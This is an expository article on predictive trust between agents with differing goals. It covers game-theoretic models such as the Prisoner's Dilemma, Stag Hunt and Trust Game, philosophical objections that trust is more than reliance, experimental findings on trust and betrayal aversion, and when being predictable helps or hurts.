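# Trust as reliable prediction: cooperation between agents with different goals

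## Games in which each agent's choice limits the other's

In predictive trust, one agent relies on another because it predicts that the other is likely enough to choose acceptably. It need not believe that the other is kind or shares its goals. Rival firms can trust each other in this sense, as can hostile governments or computer programs that work for different owners. The theory of predictive trust uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents choose.

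In game theory, a game consists of a list of agents, a list of options for each agent, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of options. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* and most textbooks call this description the normal form. A game need not be playful or competitive. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent by that agent's own goals, which may be generous. If an agent cares about famine relief, outcomes with more famine relief have higher payoffs for it. So the theory does not assume that agents are selfish, only that an agent's payoffs include everything it cares about.

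A table can represent an entire game between two agents. One agent chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each receives its payoff from the cell where the two choices intersect, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Neither agent can choose an outcome alone. In a table with two rows and two columns, choosing a row rules out two of the four outcomes, and so does choosing a column. Each agent therefore limits which outcomes the other can reach, usually without having seen the other's choice. Schelling considered the essential element of any game of strategy to be that each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and each knows that the other is in the same position.

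An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other agent does. A choice is dominant if it is a best response to everything the other might do, and strictly dominant if it is always better than every alternative. An agent with a dominant choice can choose without predicting what the other will do, but often no choice is dominant. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) describes such an equilibrium as "a complete prediction". If both agents expect that pair of strategies, neither has a reason to act differently. However, the outcome may be bad for both agents, and a game may have more than one equilibrium.

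A strategy can also involve chance. In a mixed strategy an agent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, independently of the other agent's randomizing.

### Conflict and common interest

Early game theory relied heavily on games like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling instead stressed, according to the committee's essay for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting interests with common ones. He called such situations mixed-motive games and identified them by plotting each outcome as a point, with one agent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a game of pure conflict (the fixed-sum game) all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in a game of pure common interest they lie on a line that slopes up. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by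 a line that slopes down and at least one pair joined by a line that slopes up. The term describes the relation between the agents, who are partly partners and partly competitors, not any confusion in either agent about what it wants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of a course on cooperation among AI systems, virtually all dealings between people fit the description, including those within families and sports teams.

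Two agents in the same setting can face different games, depending on what each can do and what each stands to gain. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat. In the first version, they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and there is a hot dinner on the far shore. Each would row even if the other rested, and each would also choose to row if the other rowed, since they would get home faster, so cooperation is easy. In the second version, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worth the effort only if the other rows as well, and the men are in a Stag Hunt. In the third version, each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner. Each does better to rest whatever the other does, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

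### Four games and their equilibria

In Matching Pennies two agents, Row and Column, each lay down a coin. Row wins if the faces match and Column wins if they differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Row: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, in which Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In Schelling's version, Moriarty is pursuing Holmes by train and wants to get off at the same station, while Holmes wants to get off at a different one. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing agent would do better by switching. Suppose instead that Column shows heads with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff is then *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Row should show heads if *q* is above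 one half and tails if it is below, and in both cases Column loses on average and would do better to change *q*. Neither choice is better for Row only when *q* = 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Row's coin, so in the only equilibrium both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability and have an expected payoff of 0.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other.

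| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is strictly dominant for both agents, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although it gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3. Each agent's choice also limits the payoffs the other can reach. Column can get 3 or 5 when Row cooperates, but only 0 or 1 when Row defects. Column's own choice changes its payoff by 1 or 2 points, while Row's choice changes it by 3 or 4.

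Two agents can reach an outcome that is worse for both even if neither is greedy. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each fund values the result at 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each values it at 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first values the result at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. Cleaning streets is dominant, meaning that each fund prefers it whatever the other does. Both funds therefore clean streets, and each does less good by its own measure than if both had given to the climate.

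Even a small conflict between agents' goals can lead to a poor outcome for both. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is lower, or 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Its partner then does best to choose 5, which gives it 9 rather than the 8 it would get by matching. The undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each, and neither can gain by raising its level alone. This is the only equilibrium, even though the agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4 and both agents care mostly about overall quality. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

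The Stag Hunt presents a different obstacle. The game comes from Rousseau's remark that any deer hunter would leave his post if a hare ran past. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 3 for a hare, 4 for a share of a stag, and 0 for hunting a stag alone.

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag is the best response to stag, and hare to hare, so both pairs are equilibria. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4 and expects 3. The hunters agree about which equilibrium is best, and neither is tempted to switch to hare once both are hunting stag. But doubt about each other can keep them from hunting stag, because hare brings 3 whatever the other does, and hunting stag puts that 3 at risk. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the other is equally likely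 to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare, since stag then brings only 2 on average. He concludes that rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but they need "a measure of trust" to do so.

Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because they can easily "know each others mind", while a thousand people could hardly manage it. Experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), which Skyrms cites, support Hume's claim that larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

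In the Trust Game, the truster first decides whether to deal with the trustee or walk out. If it deals, the trustee then decides whether to honour the trust or betray it.

| Outcome | Truster | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Truster walks out | 0 | 0 |
| Truster trusts, trustee honours | 20 | 20 |
| Truster trusts, trustee betrays | −100 | 100 |

A trustee that has been trusted gets 100 by betraying the truster and 20 by honouring the trust, so it betrays. A truster that foresees this leaves, and then only one outcome is possible, whatever the trustee would have chosen. The truster leaves in every Nash equilibrium of the game, because if there were any chance that it would trust, the trustee's only best response would be to betray, and the truster's best response to betrayal is to leave. Both agents therefore get 0, although each would get 20 if the truster trusted and the trustee honoured that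 trust.

Experimenters use payoffs that penalise misplaced trust less. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) describes a version in which each player gets $5 if the truster declines. Otherwise, an honest trustee takes $15 and leaves the truster $10, while a dishonest one takes $25 and leaves nothing. In a one-off game, the trustee has the same reason to betray, but the truster loses $5 from a wrong forecast and gains $5 from a right one. With payoffs of −100 and 20, the truster loses five times as much from a wrong forecast as it gains from a right one.

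The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Trust Game are all mixed-motive by Schelling's test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) slopes up and the line from (0, 5) to (5, 0) slopes down.

### Own control, partner control and joint control

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut devised a way to measure how much an agent's payoff depends on its partner's choice, which a list of equilibria does not show. Their interdependence theory, set out in 1978, splits an agent's payoffs into three components. Own control is the difference that the agent's choice makes to its payoff, averaged over the partner's options. Partner control is the difference that the partner's choice makes, averaged over the agent's own options. Joint control is the effect of the combination of choices, measured as the difference between the agent's average payoff when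 the two choices match and its average payoff when they do not.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets 5 or 1 by defecting, an average of 3, and 3 or 0 by cooperating, an average of 1.5. Own control is the difference, 1.5 in favour of defecting. Row averages 4 when Column cooperates (3 or 5) and 0.5 when Column defects (0 or 1), so partner control is 3.5. Row averages 2 when the two choices match and 2.5 when they differ, so joint control is only 0.5.

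In the Stag Hunt, Row gets 3 for hunting hare whatever its partner does and an average of 2 for hunting stag, so own control is 1 in favour of hare. Row gets 4 or 3 when its partner hunts stag, an average of 3.5, and 0 or 3 when its partner hunts hare, an average of 1.5, so partner control is 2. Joint control is also 2, because Row gets 4 or 3 when the two choices match and 0 or 3 when they differ.

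The same arithmetic works for the other games if we treat the trustee's reply in the Trust Game as fixed in advance. Kelley and Thibaut also combined the components into a degree of interdependence by dividing the sum of the squares of partner and joint control by the sum of the squares of all three components. It ranges from 0 for an agent that depends on nobody to 1 for an agent whose own choice makes no difference on average.

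| Game | Own control | Partner control | Joint control | Degree of interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.5 (defect) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 (hare) | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Trust Game, truster | 40 (walk out) | 60 | 60 | 0.82 |

All four games score high on the combined measure, but a forecast of the partner's choice can change an agent's best choice in only some of them. The advantage of the choice that own control favours equals own control plus joint control for one of the partner's choices, and own control minus joint control for the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the advantage of defecting is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 if the partner cooperates and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 if it defects. Both numbers are positive, so Row should defect whatever the forecast. In the Stag Hunt, the advantage of hunting hare is 1 + 2 = 3 if the partner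 hunts hare, but 1 − 2 = −1 if the partner hunts stag, so Row's best choice depends on the forecast. In any game with two options each, a forecast can reverse an agent's best choice exactly when joint control is larger than own control.

Own control is the margin by which an agent would prefer one option to the other if it had no idea what its partner would do and gave both of the partner's choices equal weight. Skyrms's cautious hunter, who prefers hare by 3 to 2, considers only own control. Joint control measures how much knowing the partner's choice could change his preference.

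In the Prisoner's Dilemma, partner control is more than twice own control, so most of what Row gets depends on Column. Defecting is still Row's better reply to either choice, so a prediction of Column's choice doesn't change what Row should play. The prediction is still valuable to Row if it bears on another decision, such as whether to deal with Column at all or which of several partners to look for. The Trust Game includes such a decision, because the truster can leave. By contrast, when two people are reading in separate rooms, partner and joint control are both zero, and neither has any use for a prediction of the other.

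The split describes payoffs, and it remains open whether people keep track of anything like these three quantities when they deal with one another. But it does show where the difficulty lies. Both agents can see an outcome that is better for each of them than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair of hares in the Stag Hunt, or a walk-out in the Trust Game. What must each know about the other to reach that better outcome?

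## What it means to trust by predicting

A hunter who passes up hares to go after a stag must think his partner likely enough to cooperate to justify the risk. In 1988 two social scientists defined trust as this kind of expectation. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined it as the subjective probability, or degree of belief, that another agent will perform a particular action, judged before one can check and when the action affects what one should do. The economist Partha Dasgupta, as Simpson (2023) reports in *The Value of Trust*, wrote of "correct expectations about the actions of other people" that bear on a choice one must make before one can monitor them.

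Whether to rely on someone depends on what you could gain or lose, as well as on how likely they are to do what you expect. A 90% chance that a friend will return a book is high enough to lend it, but a 90% chance that a pilot will land safely is far too low to board the plane. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman compared placing trust to placing a bet, which is worth making if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

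An agent has predictive trust in another, over a particular choice, if it relies on the other because it thinks the other is likely enough to choose acceptably. An agent relies on another when it acts in a way that would leave it worse off than holding back if the other chose badly. The trusting agent's payoffs determine which choices are acceptable and how likely an acceptable choice must be.

### The trust threshold

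Let *G* be what an agent gains by relying on its partner, compared with holding back, if the partner chooses acceptably. Let *L* be what it loses by relying, again compared with holding back, if the partner does not. If the agent gives an acceptable choice probability *p*, relying changes its expected payoff by

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Relying is worthwhile when this is above zero, so when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*. Coleman stated the rule in this form, as a comparison between the odds of winning and the ratio of the stakes. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

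*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

In the Trust Game, a truster who deals instead of walking out gains 20 if the trustee cooperates and loses 100 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 100/120, or about 83%. A truster who is 80% sure of the trustee should still walk out, because the expected gain from dealing is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag instead of hare gains 1 if the partner also hunts stag and loses 3 if he doesn't, so the threshold is 3/4. This is also the probability of hunting stag in the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, because it makes each hunter indifferent between stag and hare. With the milder payoffs that experimenters use, where the truster risks $5 to gain $5, the threshold is 1/2.

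*G* and *L* are measured against what the agent would get by holding back, so the threshold depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose the truster loses 30 by walking out of the Trust Game. Then *G* is 50, *L* is 70, and the threshold falls to 58%. An agent with poor alternatives should accept a less reliable partner. If walking out were as bad as betrayal, *L* would be 0 and any chance of good behaviour would justify dealing. An observer could then learn nothing about the truster's expectations from its decision to deal. Reliance can be forced in this way, as Faulkner (2017) points out in *The Problem of Trust*, whereas trust involves some willingness to rely.

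The payoffs in the formula are not the same as sums of money. If losing $5 matters twice as much to someone as winning $5, that person's threshold for the $5 game is 2/3. If *L* and *G* both grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same, but *p* may change because the trustee's temptation usually grows with the stakes.

### Prediction, cooperation and goodwill

You can predict an agent's behaviour accurately and still not trust it. In Simpson's example, you may predict that your worst enemy will take every opportunity to expose your flaws, but you would "trust" him to do so only as a figure of speech. You expect, with good reason, that he will almost never make a choice you find acceptable. A trustee who honours trust 85% of the time is harder to predict than that enemy, but still passes the threshold for trust in the Trust Game. People can also trust someone because of a bad forecast, and their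 trust is then real but misplaced.

Predictive trust also differs from cooperation, and either can occur without the other. Two men who each have a pair of oars and want to get home to dinner will both row, whatever each expects of the other, so they cooperate without needing trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that confidently predicts its partner will cooperate still has no reason to cooperate itself, because defecting gives it a better result whatever the partner does. *G* is negative there, and no value of *p* is high enough to justify cooperating.

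Predictive trust also doesn't require believing that the other party is benevolent. Simpson describes a group of oligarchs who agree to fix prices and to raise them at staggered times to avoid suspicion. The first to raise its price has to trust the rest to follow, when they could leave their prices alone and take its customers. They are ruthless competitors, and their trust doesn't depend on affection. Simpson also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds her irritating. Goodwill still counts as evidence, because a partner who wishes you well is more likely to choose what you would accept. But it isn't sufficient, because a devoted friend who forgets every appointment will probably also forget to drive you to the airport.

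The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a narrower account of trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you if I believe that looking after my interests in the matter at hand also serves yours, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Predictive trust can rest on any reason for expecting the partner to behave acceptably, including an interest in future dealings, habit, professional pride or fear of the law. Faulkner objects to Hardin that encapsulated interest disappears when two people deal only once. It also disappears when they know which dealing will be the last, because neither has a reason to behave well in the final round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Predictive trust could survive in such a case if the truster had some other reason to expect good behaviour.

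Immanuel Kant walked past his neighbours' windows at eight every morning, so punctually that they could rely on him as they would on a clock. If they set their clocks by him, they trusted him by the definition above, because they relied on a forecast of his conduct and would have been late for work if he had slept in. Hardin denied that this was trust, since Kant would have needed to have "their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk".

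### The objection that this is only reliance

Many philosophers side with Hardin about Kant, though not with his account of trust. Their objection goes back to Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper, according to Simpson, brought the subject into contemporary moral philosophy. Baier observed that comedians, advertisers, blackmailers and terrorists all rely on how other people will react, and that none of them thereby trusts anybody. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

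1. One can rely on a thing or a person merely by expecting it to behave in a certain way.
2. If a mere expectation fails, the person who held it is disappointed. Nobody has been betrayed by an alarm clock.
3. If trust fails, the truster may have been betrayed, and can reasonably resent it.
4. So trust contains something that a mere expectation lacks.
5. Predictive trust is reliance on an expectation and nothing more, so it isn't trust.

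Philosophers who accept the fourth step disagree about what the missing element is. Baier thought it was dependence on the other's goodwill. Richard Holton proposed that the truster takes up a "participant stance", a readiness to feel grateful if the other person does what they are trusted to do and resentful if not. Martin Hollis distinguished predictive trust, which one can have in a machine, from normative trust, which means expecting people to do what they ought. Faulkner defends a normative view, in which the truster presumes that the other person will see the truster's dependence as a reason to act well.

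Kant's neighbours fit the first two steps. If Kant stays in bed, they have made a mistake about him, but he has not wronged them. Now suppose he had promised to walk at eight so that they could set their clocks. He would be as punctual as before, and the neighbours would lose just as much if he failed, so *p*, *L* and *G* are all unchanged. Yet they would now have a complaint if he slept in. Since the forecast is the same in both cases, the objectors are right that something besides the forecast matters to the neighbours.

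A confidence trickster is a harder test for the predictive account. Imagine a man who borrows £10 every month and repays £11. The lender risks £10 to gain £1, so his threshold for lending is a 10/11, or 91%, chance of repayment. After a year of prompt repayment, he feels sure that the chance is higher than that. The man then asks for £1,000, promises £1,100, and disappears. The threshold for the large loan was still 91%, but the trickster's incentive had changed, because repaying the small loans gave him the chance to steal a large one. A defender of predictive trust can say that the lender predicted badly, because he treated a record of small loans as evidence about a large one. That explains well how he lost his money, but not why he feels wronged as well as foolish. The objectors can explain that feeling, because the man invited the lender's trust and then abused it.

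Holton's own trickster raises a different problem, because he is the one relying on someone else. He depends on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so trust must add more to reliance than dependence on goodwill, which counts against Baier's proposal. The example is also awkward for predictive trust. The trickster thinks it highly probable that his victim will hand over the money, and he has staked time and effort on it. By the definition, he has predictive trust in his victim, although hardly anyone would call this trust. The same is true of the blackmailer who relies on his victim's fear. Anyone who adopts the definition has to accept these cases as trust.

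Faulkner also argues that the basic form of trust is trust in a person, rather than trust that the person will perform a certain act. In his example, a thirsty traveller asks a householder for water from the well in front of the house. The householder refuses and goes inside. Livestock have fallen into the well and poisoned it, and he has gone to fetch clean water from a tank at the back. If the traveller had trusted him to provide water from that well, the forecast would have failed, even though the householder acted as a trustworthy person would. The example is a weaker objection to predictive trust if the traveller forecasts an acceptable choice rather than a particular act. By the traveller's own payoffs, clean water is better than poison, so the householder chose acceptably, even if the traveller didn't realise it at the time.

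The first four steps of the objection hold for some of what people call trust. The fifth follows only if "trust" names a single attitude, and Simpson argues that it doesn't. He finds counterexamples to every proposed definition. The oligarchs, for example, trust each other without goodwill, and a two-year-old who looks forward to the breakfast her father makes trusts him without any notion of obligation. Simpson infers that trust takes several forms, some of which are mainly beliefs about what another person will do. If he is right, the objectors have shown that predictive trust is only one kind of trust, and that a theory of it leaves out betrayal.

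### What cooperation needs, and what the reply gives up

Defenders of predictive trust can answer that reliance may be enough for cooperation. In each of the payoff tables, an agent's best response depends on how likely the other agent is to make each choice, and the other's motive matters only if it changes those probabilities. Simpson concedes much of this, writing that when trust matters for its results, we look for "thin" trustworthiness. The other person has to do what we rely on them to do, whatever their motive, though he excludes cooperation won by threats or deceit because it isn't freely given.

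If we accept this reply, someone who trusted and lost can revise the forecast, but has no grounds for complaint or resentment unless there was also a promise or some other obligation. This account also leaves out the respect that trusting can express. Simpson imagines asking a stranger the way to the station, thanking her, and immediately asking the person beside her the same question. The second question is a sensible way to improve a forecast, but it insults the first stranger.

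Some critics think that the reply gives up trust altogether. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued that if we should rely on people exactly as far as the evidence warrants, then "trust" is only another name for careful strategic thinking. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word should be kept for relations between family, friends and lovers. In *Trust as a Social Reality*, the sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985) treat trust as an alternative to rational prediction. People lack the time and resources to predict most of what might happen, so they trust by acting as if many bad outcomes had no chance of occurring. A defender of predictive trust can accept that nobody calculates *p* in daily life. A rough expectation is enough, but only if it would change when the evidence did.

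A partner's motive also matters for prediction. Simpson observes that people who cooperate because of a threat or a deception stop when they escape the threat or discover the deception, whereas people who accept another's trust as a reason to act well may remain reliable through many changes of circumstance. A truster who has only a record of good behaviour can't tell which kind of partner it has. Although predictive trust doesn't require goodwill, a careful predictor will therefore want to know the partner's reasons.

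The most difficult case for predictive trust is a one-time exchange with a stranger. In Faulkner's example, an investor has £100 to keep or transfer to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies any transfer by four. If the investor transfers it all, he gains £100 if the trustee sends back half and loses £100 if the trustee sends back nothing, so he can expect a gain only if the probability of getting half back is above 1/2. But the two will never meet again, and the investor knows nothing about the trustee except that he, like anyone, has a general reason to keep the money. It is hard to see what could justify a probability above 1/2.

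Philip Pettit answers that trusting someone can raise the probability that they will behave well. Most people want others to think well of them. The investor's transfer shows the trustee that the investor thinks well of him, and he could keep that good opinion by sharing. If Pettit is right, the *p* in the threshold has to be the probability that the trustee will behave well given that the investor has trusted him. Faulkner replies that the trustee also wants the £400, and that an ignorant investor has no grounds to think the trustee wants esteem more. David Gauthier argued that people disposed to cooperate with similarly disposed people do better than people who take every advantage, because they get more offers of cooperation. Faulkner answers that this justifies the transfer only if such people are common or recognisable enough, and the investor would need evidence for that.

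Faulkner's own solution is that a trusting person presumes, without evidence, that the trustee will see the transfer as a reason to share. People can reasonably presume this because they value trusting and being trustworthy in themselves. He grants that concrete evidence against a trustee would normally destroy this trust, and that calculating from people's preferences is sometimes the best way to predict what they will do.

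The disagreement depends largely on how ignorant people ever are. An investor who knows nothing about a particular trustee may still know roughly how people treat money entrusted to them, which is enough to make a prediction. Faulkner would say that the problem he raises doesn't arise for an investor with that knowledge. If so, predictive trust covers most dealings with strangers, but it can't help an investor who lacks even that knowledge.

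### Whether people treat trust as a bet

Experimenters have put thousands of people in roughly the position of Faulkner's investor. In 1995 the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave people $10 each and let them send any part of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenters tripled whatever a person sent, and the partner could return as much or as little as they liked. Only two of the 32 senders sent nothing. The average sender sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin (2011) later combined 162 such experiments, with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders sent about half of what they had, and partners returned about 37% of what they received. When the experimenter triples the transfer, a sender breaks even if the partner returns a third, so senders gained slightly on average.

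These experiments show that people risk losing money to strangers, but not why they do it. A sender may expect a profit, enjoy a gamble or wish to be generous, and could send the same amount for any of these reasons.

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) designed an experiment to separate trust from ordinary risk-taking. A participant could take a safe 10 points, with 10 for the partner, or trust the partner. If the partner honoured the trust, both got 15; if not, the participant got 8 and the partner 22. Participants chose by naming the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would trust, which the experimenters then compared with the actual share of partners who honoured trust. With *L* = 2 and *G* = 5, someone who cared only about expected points would name 2/7, or 29%. Participants named 32% on average when a chance device determined the outcome, and 54% when a person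 did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the difference to betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing through another person's choice beyond the loss itself.

Betrayal aversion can be modelled as an extra loss of *b* points in the bet, so that a betrayed participant loses 2 + *b*. A threshold of 54% then implies (2 + *b*)/(7 + *b*) = 0.54, so *b* is about 3.9. On this reading, the betrayal itself hurt the average participant about twice as much as losing the 2 points. This pattern fits the objectors' view, because people who saw a partner as only an unreliable device would have named the same probability in both conditions.

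In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer report results that seem to contradict this view. Their participants could keep $5 or give it to a stranger, for whom it became $20, and the stranger could then return $10 or keep everything. The researchers asked each participant how likely the stranger was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would require before betting $5 on a lottery to win $10. A participant who treated trust as a bet would give the money only if they thought the chance of its return was at least as high as the chance they required in the lottery.

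| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required for the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants who should have trusted, by their own two figures | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Strangers who returned money | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people trusted as their own answers justified. This result depends partly on the high chance of winning that people required to accept the lottery. A required chance of 62% implies that the average participant gave a loss 1.6 times the weight of an equal gain, and 75% implies 3 times. If losses and equal gains had the same weight, the threshold would be 1/2, and the average estimate in the second study would justify trusting, but the average in the first would not.

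Dunning and colleagues argue that the extra trust comes from a felt obligation. Keeping the money suggests that the stranger is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult someone that way. They tested this by having the stranger flip a coin to decide whether to return the money, so that keeping the $5 no longer reflected on the stranger's character. The proportion who gave their money fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin slightly improved their chances of getting money back. Making the decision completely private did not reduce trust, so a wish to look good can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier study by the same group, 41% of those who trusted said they didn't want to or were ambivalent, while only 18% said they shouldn't or were ambivalent about whether they should. The philosopher Origgi, in *On the Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful*, describes a similar pressure not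 to let down someone who asks for your trust, and to honour the trust that someone gives you.

The researchers also presented the same payoffs in two forms. In two studies, 63% and 56% of participants trusted their partner in a trust game, but only 31% and 36% took the equivalent risk when both people chose at the same time from a table. Participants were somewhat more pessimistic about their partners in the second form, but Dunning and colleagues say this explains only part of the gap. The trust game reminded people of doing favours and giving presents, while the table reminded them of poker and chess. So a person may apply different thresholds to two games with identical payoffs.

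People demanded better odds from a person than from chance in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, but trusted a person more readily than a coin in Dunning's. The difference in procedure may explain this. Refusing a particular stranger implies an accusation, but naming a minimum probability for a whole pool of partners doesn't, so people's dislike of betrayal can affect the number they choose. Dunning and colleagues find that people do expect to feel betrayed if the stranger keeps the money, but that whether they trust is predicted by how tense or guilty they would feel about refusing, not by how betrayed they expect to feel.

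Even so, expectations affect trust. Across the group's earlier studies, tension and guilt about refusing accounted for 13% of the variation in who trusted, not much more than the 9% accounted for by the expected chance of repayment. Most of the variation remained unexplained. When the researchers raised participants' expectations, more of them trusted. People's choices in these games therefore depend only partly on what they predict, and a researcher who wants to know their predictions has to ask for them separately.

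Participants also underestimated how many strangers would return the money. They guessed about half, but at least 79% did. A participant who gave up $5 could expect to get back $7.90 in the first study and $9 in the second. People who trusted out of a sense of obligation therefore did better on average than those who kept their money because they were pessimistic. Someone who had predicted the strangers' behaviour accurately would also have trusted them.

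## When being predictable hurts and when it helps

Whether an agent should want another agent to predict it depends first on whether the two can gain anything together. The honest strangers in Dunning's experiments would have earned more if people had predicted them better, because anyone who doubted them kept the $5. A player in Matching Pennies does better when it is unpredictable, because its opponent can use any information about the player's next choice to win.

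### Fixed-sum and variable-sum games

A game between two agents is fixed-sum if there are positive numbers *a* and *b*, and some number *c*, such that

*a* × (Row's payoff) + *b* × (Column's payoff) = *c*

at every outcome. In a zero-sum game *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, as in the table for Matching Pennies. The definition includes *a* and *b* because payoffs have no natural unit. If we double all of an agent's payoffs, or add 5 to each, the agent will still make the same choices.

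For this reason the sum of the payoffs is meaningless, as Abram Demski (2020) argues in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*. Suppose we add 5 to each of Row's payoffs in Matching Pennies and multiply each of Column's by 10. Row now gets 6 for a match and 4 for a mismatch, while Column gets −10 and 10. The payoffs add up to −4 for a match and 14 for a mismatch, so the game no longer looks zero-sum. But Row still wants a match, Column still wants a mismatch, and the equilibrium doesn't change. The definition still applies with *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, since the weighted sum is then 50 at every outcome.

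Rescaling can't change whether some outcome is better for both agents than another. Demski calls a game "completely adversarial" if every change of outcome that helps one agent hurts the other. If the agents can also choose outcomes by lottery, the completely adversarial games are exactly the fixed-sum ones. For example, in a game whose only outcomes are (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0), no outcome is better for both agents than another, but both prefer a coin toss between (0, 4) and (4, 0), which gives each an average of 2, to (1, 1). If all the outcomes lie on a single downward-sloping line, no lottery can improve on an outcome for both agents. In a variable-sum game, some outcome or lottery over outcomes is better for both agents than another. Every two-agent game is either fixed-sum or variable-sum, unless one of the agents doesn't care what happens.

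In everyday speech, people call theft and elections zero-sum because property or power only changes hands. Demski suggests saying that politics is zero-sum "in political power", which leaves room for outcomes that both parties would hate, such as a civil war. He worries that people who hear "zero-sum" alone will treat the other side as a pure opponent. They would be right to in a true fixed-sum game. *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation* (Damer and Gini, 2008) excludes such games from its setting for testing cooperative computer agents, because neither agent could gain except at the other's expense.

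### The price of being read

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every fixed-sum game with a finite number of options has a value, *v*. Row has a mixed strategy that earns it at least *v* on average whatever Column does, and Column has one that holds Row to *v* on average whatever Row does. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is Row's expected payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy *x* and Column uses *y*, this minimax theorem states that

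max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

On the left, Row announces its mixed strategy and Column picks the reply that hurts Row most. On the right, Column announces first. Since the two sides are equal, an agent that announces its best mixed strategy loses nothing by going first.

For example, suppose a tennis server's chance of winning the point depends on where they serve and on which side the receiver expects the ball.

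| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 50% | 80% |
| Serve right | 70% | 60% |

If the server aims left a quarter of the time, it wins 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 70 = 65% of points against a receiver who expects left, and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65% against one who expects right. Even a receiver who knows these proportions exactly can't push the server below 65%. But if the receiver could tell from the ball toss where each serve was going, the server would win only 50% of its left serves and 60% of its right serves, or 57.5% overall. It would then do better to serve right every time, which would win 60%.

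Revealing a policy is therefore safe in a fixed-sum game if the policy is the optimal mixed strategy. Revealing a poor policy or the actual move hurts the player. If a receiver knows that the server aims left half the time, the receiver will always expect left, and the server will win 60% of the time.

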